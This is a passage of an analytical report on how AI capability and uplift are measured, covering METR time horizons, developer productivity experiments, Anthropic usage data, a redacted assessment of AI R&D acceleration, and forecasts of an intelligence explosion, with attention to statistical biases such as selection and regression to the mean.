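The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1, so a one-unit increase in capability raises the log-odds of a WinoGrande score by 1. Using a different reference benchmark changed the results very little.

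Equal steps on this scale need not be equally valuable. The distances between models on it depend partly on the S-shaped curve that the formula assumes. With that curve, going from 90% to 99% on a benchmark takes a slightly larger increase in capability than going from 50% to 90%. If scores instead rise in a straight line until they reach 100%, going from 90% to 99% takes less than a quarter of the increase needed to go from 50% to 90%. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, which predicted scores about equally well, so the data do not show how far apart models near the maximum score are.

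The scale also doesn't measure what people can do with a model. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet many people found the second improvement less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the change less noticeable, and warn that their estimates for early models are unreliable. A unit of capability may also have been worth less to users at the higher level. To test this, researchers would have to compare capability with a separate measure of real-world results.

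### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in a more familiar unit, human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes with 50% probability. It reflects how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve in which every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

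Time horizons have no maximum, but they are estimated from tasks of limited length. Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks, the longest available, and each doubling of length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.6. Its log-odds at eight hours are 1.39, so they reach zero (a 50% success rate) after 2.3 more doublings, which gives a time horizon of about 40 hours. If each doubling lowered the log-odds by 0.8, the horizon would be only about 27 hours. No available task is long enough to test which estimate is right.

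METR's February 2026 progress report described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. It published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, progress on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that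 take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier saturation was therefore due to the limits of the tasks, and progress continued.

Uncertainty about how long people need for each task also affects the results. In METR's earlier set of 228 tasks, 29% had no usable measured time, so METR relied on an expert's estimate. Errors in the recorded times make success seem to fall more slowly with task length, just as noise in a test score flattens a returns curve. For the most capable models, METR then has to extend a curve that is too shallow, which makes the estimated horizons too long. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting for this might shorten them by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

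Averaging only the successful human attempts shortens the estimated time horizons, because people who fail would often have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of growth is more certain than any particular horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short, and METR would probably have underestimated the rate of growth.

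The time horizon is also more sensitive to faulty tasks at higher levels of reliability. In January 2026, METR pointed out that if faults kept every model's success rate at or below 98%, no model would have a time horizon at 99% reliability, however capable it was. METR also estimated that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths.

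### Is each doubling equally hard?

A logarithmic scale gives every doubling of the time horizon the same height, but the doublings may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and allowed the relation between difficulty and the time humans take to be curved instead of assuming a straight line. The curves predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures they used.

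Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take over most of the range, but hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and their own estimates of underlying capability, when rescaled, almost match METR's original graph.

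The same problem could occur with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the relation between task length and difficulty must stay linear beyond that. A small improvement in capability would produce a huge jump in the time horizon if difficulty hardly rises with length past that point. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could appear to plateau while models keep improving at the same rate.

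### Which questions a benchmark contains

Benchmark designers often keep the questions that current models fail, because easy questions provide little information. Suppose they start with 1,000 questions, of which 30 are faulty and impossible to pass. A leading model fails those 30 and 97 others, so the designers keep only these 127. Suppose also that the model failed 40 of those 97 through bad luck and would answer them correctly on a second attempt. Its score on the new benchmark would then rise from zero to 31% without any improvement in the model, which is another example of regression to the mean.

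The selection also raises the share of faulty questions from 3% in the original set to 24% in the new one, so even a perfect model could score no more than 76%. This kind of selection exaggerates progress soon after a benchmark's release and hides it later, so steady improvement can look like a rapid rise followed by a plateau.

Replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones can make progress look like decline. In the table, the newer model has three times the older model's odds of success on every test, but each developer reports only the two tests that were most informative at the time.

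| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96% | 99% (not reported) |
| Medium | 60% | 82% |
| Hard | 10% (not reported) | 25% |
| Average of reported scores | 78% | 53.5% |

Developers change which benchmark scores they report. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Indian models get their best results on these two tests. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 probably don't do badly on them, since several other leading models score above 90% on MMLU. A scale that joins old and new tests can handle such gaps, but only if enough models have scores on both.

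To check whether selective reporting exaggerates progress, Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks for which a leading developer had published a result with others for which none had. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress at the rate they estimated. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large, so this gap is not good evidence of bias.

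New tasks can change a trend even when the method stays the same. In January 2026, METR reported that a larger set of tasks had lowered its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and had raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises annual growth in time horizons from about 10-fold to about 17-fold. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

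Most benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can grade. Developers can train models on such tasks more easily, because the training method behind much of the progress in coding and mathematics needs a clear signal of success. Trends on these tasks therefore probably overstate progress in work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, although the employees' tasks were also harder. Nobody has yet measured how fast models are improving at work that is hard to check, and Matt Putz of METR expects this to remain difficult.

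## Which workers and tasks enter studies of AI's effects

Studies of people at work can include tasks that no benchmark can grade. They usually measure uplift, the change in speed, quality or output when people use AI. But people can refuse to take part, and they often choose which tasks researchers see. If those choices depend on how much they expect AI to help, the measured uplift will differ from the average across all their work. METR, which developed the time horizon, had this problem in the second of its two experiments on software developers.

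### METR's first experiment

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

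Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

The developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Several earlier studies without this safeguard found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they measured output by things like lines of code, which can increase without more useful work getting done. In METR's experiment, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, even though they took longer. Other studies set artificial tasks. In one, developers were 56% faster with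 AI, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and the AI model's training data probably included many similar programs.

Becker and colleagues chose experts because researchers had studied them less. Experts working on familiar code may have little to gain from an assistant. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complex projects, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other developers or later models, and they could not rule out that people who relied heavily on AI had been less willing to take part.

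### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and some of the projects were smaller and newer than those in the first experiment.

| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
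| 10 returning | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and the results for returning and new developers differ by only about one standard error. The returning developers' result differs from the original result by a little over two standard errors, so AI had probably become more helpful to them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the data as suggesting "material acceleration", but METR's full account of the experiment (2026) calls the data only very weak evidence of how much uplift had increased. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticised posts that presented the 18% as an established finding.

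METR thinks the results are probably a lower bound on the true uplift for these developers, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI, but METR thinks the main cause was their higher expectations of AI.

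Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If they tended to give up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the recorded times for the tasks they finished without AI would be too short, which would again hide some of the uplift. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long each task took. Some also reported that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, differed with and without AI.

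The argument for a lower bound assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. The first experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since developers expected AI to speed them up and it slowed them down. But people who misjudge the average effect can still be right about which tasks will benefit more than others. The blogger TFD (2026) tested this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This suggests their forecasts were somewhat informative, but TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty.

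### How much uplift withheld tasks could hide

Suppose developers withhold 30% of their tasks, on which AI would save half the time, and AI saves 4% on the tasks they submit. Researchers will find a saving of 4%. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true saving is

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 4% ≈ 18%

The table shows the true saving under other assumptions. In every case, researchers would still find 4%.

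| Share of tasks withheld | AI saves 25% on withheld tasks | AI saves 50% | AI saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 30% | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| 50% | 15% | 27% | 47% |

METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld tasks, and nobody knows how many tasks they withheld. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, only 10% of all tasks would be missing. If AI saved 50% of the time on those, the true average saving would be about 9%. But withheld tasks may be unusually long. If they make up 30% of tasks and each would take three times as long by hand as the others, AI would save about 30% of total working time, compared with 18% if all tasks were equally long.

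TFD made a rough adjustment for missing tasks and developers. It assumed that half of each were missing, that the missing tasks resembled those with large forecast savings, and that the missing developers resembled the one in the study who gained most, whose tasks took an estimated 25% less time. This gave an estimated time saving of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, but the method cannot account for tasks unlike any in the data. For example, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it is a 90% saving, far above any of TFD's estimates.

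### Other ways to measure uplift

METR proposed six alternatives to its original design. Most remove one kind of selection but leave another problem, or create one.

| Alternative | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people may agree to work without AI | Short experiments may miss long projects |
| Each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing | Developers have less reason to withhold particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and the estimates are less precise |
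| Everyone does the same task | Developers cannot choose the task | The task may not represent their normal work |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | People choose when to use it |
| Questionnaires | Researchers can reach many people cheaply | People misjudge their own uplift |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No volunteers needed | They do not show how much people gain |

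METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers, between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR had expected a gap because people use AI for extra tasks that have become quick but are not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

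Even the figures for value may be too high. Seven people reported an uplift of ten times or more on at least two measures. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their uplift. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. For example, AI might triple the value of work for 20% of people and multiply it by 1.2 for everyone else. If 5% of the first group and 1.25% of the second responded, the overall response rate would be 2% and each group would supply half the answers. The average answer would be 2.1, although the true average would be 1.56.

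METR's own staff responded to the survey at a much higher rate and reported the lowest uplift of any group. METR tentatively attributes the low uplift to the staff knowing about the first experiment and becoming more cautious. Alternatively, staff who gained little from AI may have answered the survey while similar people elsewhere ignored it.

The second experiment probably lost the people who relied most on AI, and the survey probably attracted them, so the true uplift may lie between the two estimates. That range is wide, from working about 1.2 times as fast in the experiment (an 18% cut in task time) to three times in the survey. The survey also took place several months later and covered a wider range of jobs.

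METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which all participants had eight hours of active working time to do the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

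Participants in the pilot could not withhold tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. METR could also assign the level of capability at random, which is impossible in research on human ability. If enough people take part, a difference in results must come from the model and not from the kind of person who chooses it. Researchers could trace part of a returns curve directly by repeating the experiment with several models. The pilot compares only two models on one task with an easily measured result, so it cannot show whether returns flatten, or how much either model helps compared with no AI.

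### Tasks that people bring to AI

In METR's second experiment, developers withheld the tasks they most wanted to do with AI. Records of ordinary AI use have the opposite problem, because people bring the tasks they expect AI to do well. For its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from the Claude.ai website and app, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Most of the conversations involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude judged whether it had succeeded at each task and estimated how long a person would have taken.

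| Source of tasks | Task length at which Claude succeeds half the time |
|---|---|
| METR's fixed set of tasks | 2 hours |
| Business use through the API | About 3.5 hours |
| Conversations on Claude.ai | About 19 hours |

Anthropic says its figures differ from METR's because users can split a long task into steps and correct Claude as it works, and because they bring tasks they are more confident will succeed. Businesses using the API presumably choose suitable tasks too, so task choice may not explain why the Claude.ai figure is more than five times the API figure. The help people give during a conversation may explain more of that difference.

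When users choose which tasks to give AI, its success rate can seem to fall much more slowly with task length than it does across all tasks. Suppose that 70% of one-hour tasks suit AI, and that it succeeds at 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Only 10% of ten-hour tasks suit it, and it succeeds at 60% of those and 5% of the rest. Across all tasks, its success rate falls from 62% at one hour to about 11% at ten. If people give it only suitable tasks, the observed rate falls from 80% to 60%, and someone who extrapolated from those two figures would conclude that AI could manage tasks far longer than ten hours.

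Selection also affects comparisons by task difficulty. Anthropic found that Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that required a college degree, against 70% of those that required less than a high school education. It estimated a larger speed-up on college-level tasks (12 times) than on high-school-level ones (9 times). These figures may accurately describe the tasks people use Claude for, but they don't show how it would do on a random sample of college-level tasks.

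Failures also reduce the benefit of a speed-up. Using its estimates of the time saved on each task, Anthropic calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. After allowing for tasks the AI failed to complete successfully, it lowered this to 1.2 points using data from Claude.ai and 1.0 using data from the API.

Studies that compare new and experienced users can also be biased because some people stop using AI. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and got successful answers more often, which it presents as evidence that they had learned to use Claude better. But suppose that half of new users succeed 80% of the time, the other half succeed 50% of the time, and half of the less successful group then quit. The average success rate among those who remain rises from 65% to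 70%, even if nobody has learned anything. To measure learning, researchers would need to follow the same people from the start and include those who quit.

### Does AI help weaker workers most?

Becker and colleagues note that studies of AI at work tend to find larger benefits for less experienced workers, which narrows performance gaps between people. If so, AI may reduce the returns to human ability. But the pattern can also appear when AI helps everyone equally, either because the best workers cannot score any higher on the measure or because researchers compare people with their own earlier scores.

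The first problem is a ceiling effect. Suppose weak workers complete 60% of their tasks correctly and strong workers 95%, and AI triples everyone's odds of success. The weak workers improve by 22 percentage points, to 82%, and the strong workers by only 3 points, to 98%, even though their gains are identical on a log-odds scale.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and gave better answers. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. A ceiling on measured performance could hide improvement among the best agents but could not cause this decline in quality.

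Agents ranked highest on recent results have usually had some good luck, so regression to the mean could lower their later results. Comparing them with agents who did not yet have the AI assistant removes this effect, but only if the researchers ranked both groups in the same way and over the same period. The larger gains for less experienced agents are safer evidence, because length of service is not a noisy score.

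An older experiment shows how much the choice of comparison could matter. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave management consultants a task without AI, then randomly assigned some to use GPT-4 on a similar one. Among those who used AI, consultants who scored below average on the first task improved on their own first scores by 43%, and those who scored above average improved by 17%.

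Those figures could arise even if GPT-4 helped everyone equally. Suppose that scores on the first task average 100 with an SD of 20, that half of their variance is noise, and that GPT-4 adds 28 points to everyone's score.

| Group on the first task | First score | Second score without AI | Second score with AI | Gain over own first score | Gain over similar people without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
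| Below average | 84 | 92 | 120 | 43% | 30% |
| Above average | 116 | 108 | 136 | 17% | 26% |

In this example, regression to the mean accounts for most of the weaker group's apparent advantage. The remaining difference, between 30% and 26%, arises only because 28 points is a larger percentage of a lower score. This may not have happened in the experiment, where the scores may have been much less noisy. The experiment included consultants without AI, so researchers can check by comparing consultants who used AI with those who did not, separately for low and high scorers.

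In METR's first experiment, AI slowed developers down more on familiar types of task than on unfamiliar ones. The developers rated their familiarity before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Becker and colleagues compared times with and without AI in each familiarity group, so regression to the mean could not create the difference, and completion time has no ceiling that would hide a speed-up here. They call the evidence moderate, and they collected the ratings only for the latter half of the tasks.

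There is also a plausible reason for AI to help weaker workers more. The customer-support assistant was trained on past conversations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it passed on the best agents' methods, which those agents already knew. If so, the AI itself partly limited top workers' gains, and a more capable model could help them more. METR's returning developers fit this explanation, since AI probably slowed these experts down in early 2025 and probably sped them up later that year. Results from older models may therefore be a poor guide to how much today's models help experts.

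### Redacted evidence from Anthropic

AI developers have the best data on whether AI speeds up AI research, but they decide how much of it to publish. METR, which took no payment, based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on unusually wide access to one developer's data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

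METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Like most benchmark trends, METR's estimate may overstate progress on work that is harder to grade.

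The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

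The estimate also depends on whether it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the internal models make this hard to believe. Because internal models exist before their public release, the comparison with the earlier period is fair only if METR treated that period's models in the same way.

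METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic's code output provides another, less reliable estimate. Anthropic reported that contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied coding agents alone gave researchers an uplift of more than two times. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote more code with AI but took longer over the same tasks, which gives reason to doubt this assumption. Some of Kwa's colleagues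 disagree with his conclusion.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The more complete private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

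Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is less misleading than a developer publishing only its best benchmark scores, because METR saw the hidden evidence before reaching its conclusions. But outsiders cannot judge whether they would have interpreted that evidence the same way. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes the case for acceleration stronger than it looks in public. That may be true, but METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

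The redactions matter most for the question of diminishing returns. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot tell how thoroughly METR could test for one.

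## Forecasts that extrapolate from human ability or benchmark trends

In a 2017 essay arguing against an intelligence explosion, Chollet cited people with very high IQs as part of his evidence. He reasoned that if the brain alone determined how well someone solves problems, these people would lead extraordinary lives and solve problems that no one else had solved, but he thought that they don't. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person.

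### Which of Chollet's arguments need a human plateau?

The argument from high IQs works only if returns barely rise with ability at the top of the human range, and the human evidence mostly contradicts this. Earnings in Finland and Norway, patents in Finland and the later achievements of Olympiad contestants all keep rising with test scores. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Chollet by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. This reply is weaker because people remember these three for their success, and a few famous successes cannot show the shape of the returns curve any better than Feynman's modest IQ can.

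Chollet also set a standard that no level of achievement could meet. He expected very high IQs to bring "proportionally exceptional" attainment, but IQ has no true zero, so an IQ of 180 isn't 1.5 times as much intelligence as an IQ of 120.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.)

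| Chollet's argument | Does it need a human plateau? | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|---|
| People with very high IQs do not achieve exceptional things | Yes | People differ very little compared with how much minds could differ |
| No method beats chance on all possible problems, so general intelligence does not exist | No | The real world is orderly, and methods that exploit this order work on many problems |
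| Intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture | Partly, since Chollet cites high-IQ people as evidence | An AI needs some experience, but perhaps not much |
| Civilisations build AI, and individual minds cannot | No | The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing itself |
| When one part of a system improves, other parts hold it back, so progress is linear | No | The world economy has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks |

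Yudkowsky's first reply would hold even if returns to ability did level off among the most able people. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and nobody could have predicted the Moon landings by studying the smartest chimpanzees. This is range restriction at the level of a species, because people are too alike for their differences to reveal a limit on AI. For the same reason, optimists can't use those differences to show that returns stay steep far beyond human ability.

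Chollet's strongest argument is the one about bottlenecks. The world economy has grown exponentially, which refutes his claim that complex systems never do so in practice, but it also gained people and machines as it grew, so its history doesn't show what extra intelligence alone would do. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has recently progressed at a linear rate. He blames human bureaucracies but offers no evidence in his reply to Chollet.

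In March 2026 Chollet made a different argument, which Noahpinion quotes. He described intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, and compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, where improvements become marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. Chollet accepts that smart people have not quite reached this limit, and that machines will be faster and have better memories, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools. His argument doesn't require returns to level off within the human range, so a rising human returns curve cannot refute it. Returns might still level off just above the best human.

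### From the best human researchers to better ones

Other forecasters use differences between people to argue that returns are steep. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research. Much of their estimate depends on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. They asked eight friends, current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times overall and 3.25 times from better taste alone.

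They then extended this gap beyond the human range:

1. An AI that matches the best human researcher, but runs in many fast copies, speeds up progress in AI software 25-fold.
2. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is better than the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median.
3. Each gap multiplies progress by 3.25, so two gaps multiply it by 3.25², or about 10.
4. The superintelligent researcher therefore speeds up progress 250-fold.

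Their later AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, expresses taste in SDs. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. If every SD multiplies taste by the same factor, that factor is about 1.53, and an AI 9 SDs above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste. The model also assumes an upper limit on taste, which slows this growth.

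Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate beyond the human range because they see no sign that taste levels off among the best researchers, and because they think it would be a coincidence if the best person measured so far were exactly at the limit. They guess that the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's best as today's best are above their peers, but call this highly speculative.

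The extension greatly shortens their timetable. They estimate that people working without AI's help would need 19 years to get from an AI equal to the best researcher to a superintelligent researcher, and 95 more to reach an AI far better than people at everything. With a speed-up that grows from 25-fold to 250-fold and then 2,000-fold, those 114 years of work would take less than six months. If the speed-up stayed at 25-fold, they would take about four and a half years. Both calculations use central estimates, which are very uncertain. The 80% interval for the 19 years runs from 2.3 to 380.

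### How the same people can yield forecasts of 0.25, 2 or 8

Estimates based on the most successful people can be far too low or far too high. Suppose again that the returns curve is straight, with each SD of ability adding 0.5 SD of output. A forecaster studies the 1% of people with the greatest output to estimate how much output 4 more SDs of ability would add.

| Method | Gain per SD of ability | Forecast for 4 more SDs |
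|---|---|---|
| Fit a line within the top group | 0.06 SD | 0.25 SD |
| Group the whole population by ability and compare average output | 0.5 SD | 2 SDs |
| Divide the top group's lead in output by its lead in ability | 2 SDs | 8 SDs |

The line within the group is too flat because its less able members needed more luck to get in. The division gives too high an estimate. The group averages 2.67 SDs above the mean in output and 1.33 in ability, so dividing one by the other gives 2. But 1.33 SDs of ability account for only 0.67 SD of the lead in output, and the other 2 SDs came from luck and other advantages. Two forecasters using these methods on the same people could therefore disagree by a factor of 32, with the true value somewhere between their estimates.

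Estimates of research taste may contain the second error if the people surveyed judged "the best" by results, which also depend on projects, colleagues, computing power and luck. Suppose that the figure of 3.7 describes researchers 3.1 SDs above the median in results, and that skill and the logarithm of results correlate at 0.7. Researchers 3.1 SDs above the median in skill would be 2.5 times as productive as the median. Someone twice as far above the median in skill would be 6 times as productive, rather than the 14 times obtained by extrapolating directly from 3.7.

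Selective hiring could cause an error in the other direction. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten. Skill probably varies less within such a company than across the field. If the company's SD is half the field's, a factor of 1.53 per company SD equals 2.3 per field SD. A forecaster who confused the two would underestimate the value of taste. Nobody knows which error is larger, and a median of eight informal guesses is too uncertain to settle it.

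Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite differences in pay as evidence that researchers vary widely, but Rosen's superstar effect can turn small differences in skill into huge differences in pay. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) applies this idea to AI companies, where the top researchers earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues. Suppose a company can run only ten large experiments, and a star learns something from three of them while a very good researcher learns from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they learn from the same two. The star has only 1.5 times as many insights, but the extra one may justify an enormous salary if it improves a product with a billion users. Top researchers may also earn more because they manage teams or know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run. However, Epoch AI doubts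 that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely much on pay as evidence.

Some forecasts of very powerful AI don't assume that it will have superhuman research taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models AI progress from trends in computing power and algorithms, using deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032, and in most simulations research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. Extrapolating from the best human researchers therefore affects forecasts of how suddenly AI will improve more than forecasts of whether it will become very powerful.

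### Why many benchmark forecasts were too low

Forecasts based on benchmark trends have an advantage over those based on the range of human ability, because they can soon be checked against new AI models. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's time horizon to predict when AI will fully automate coding. Within three months of publishing its forecasting model, it moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation from late 2029 to mid-2028.

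Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
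| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
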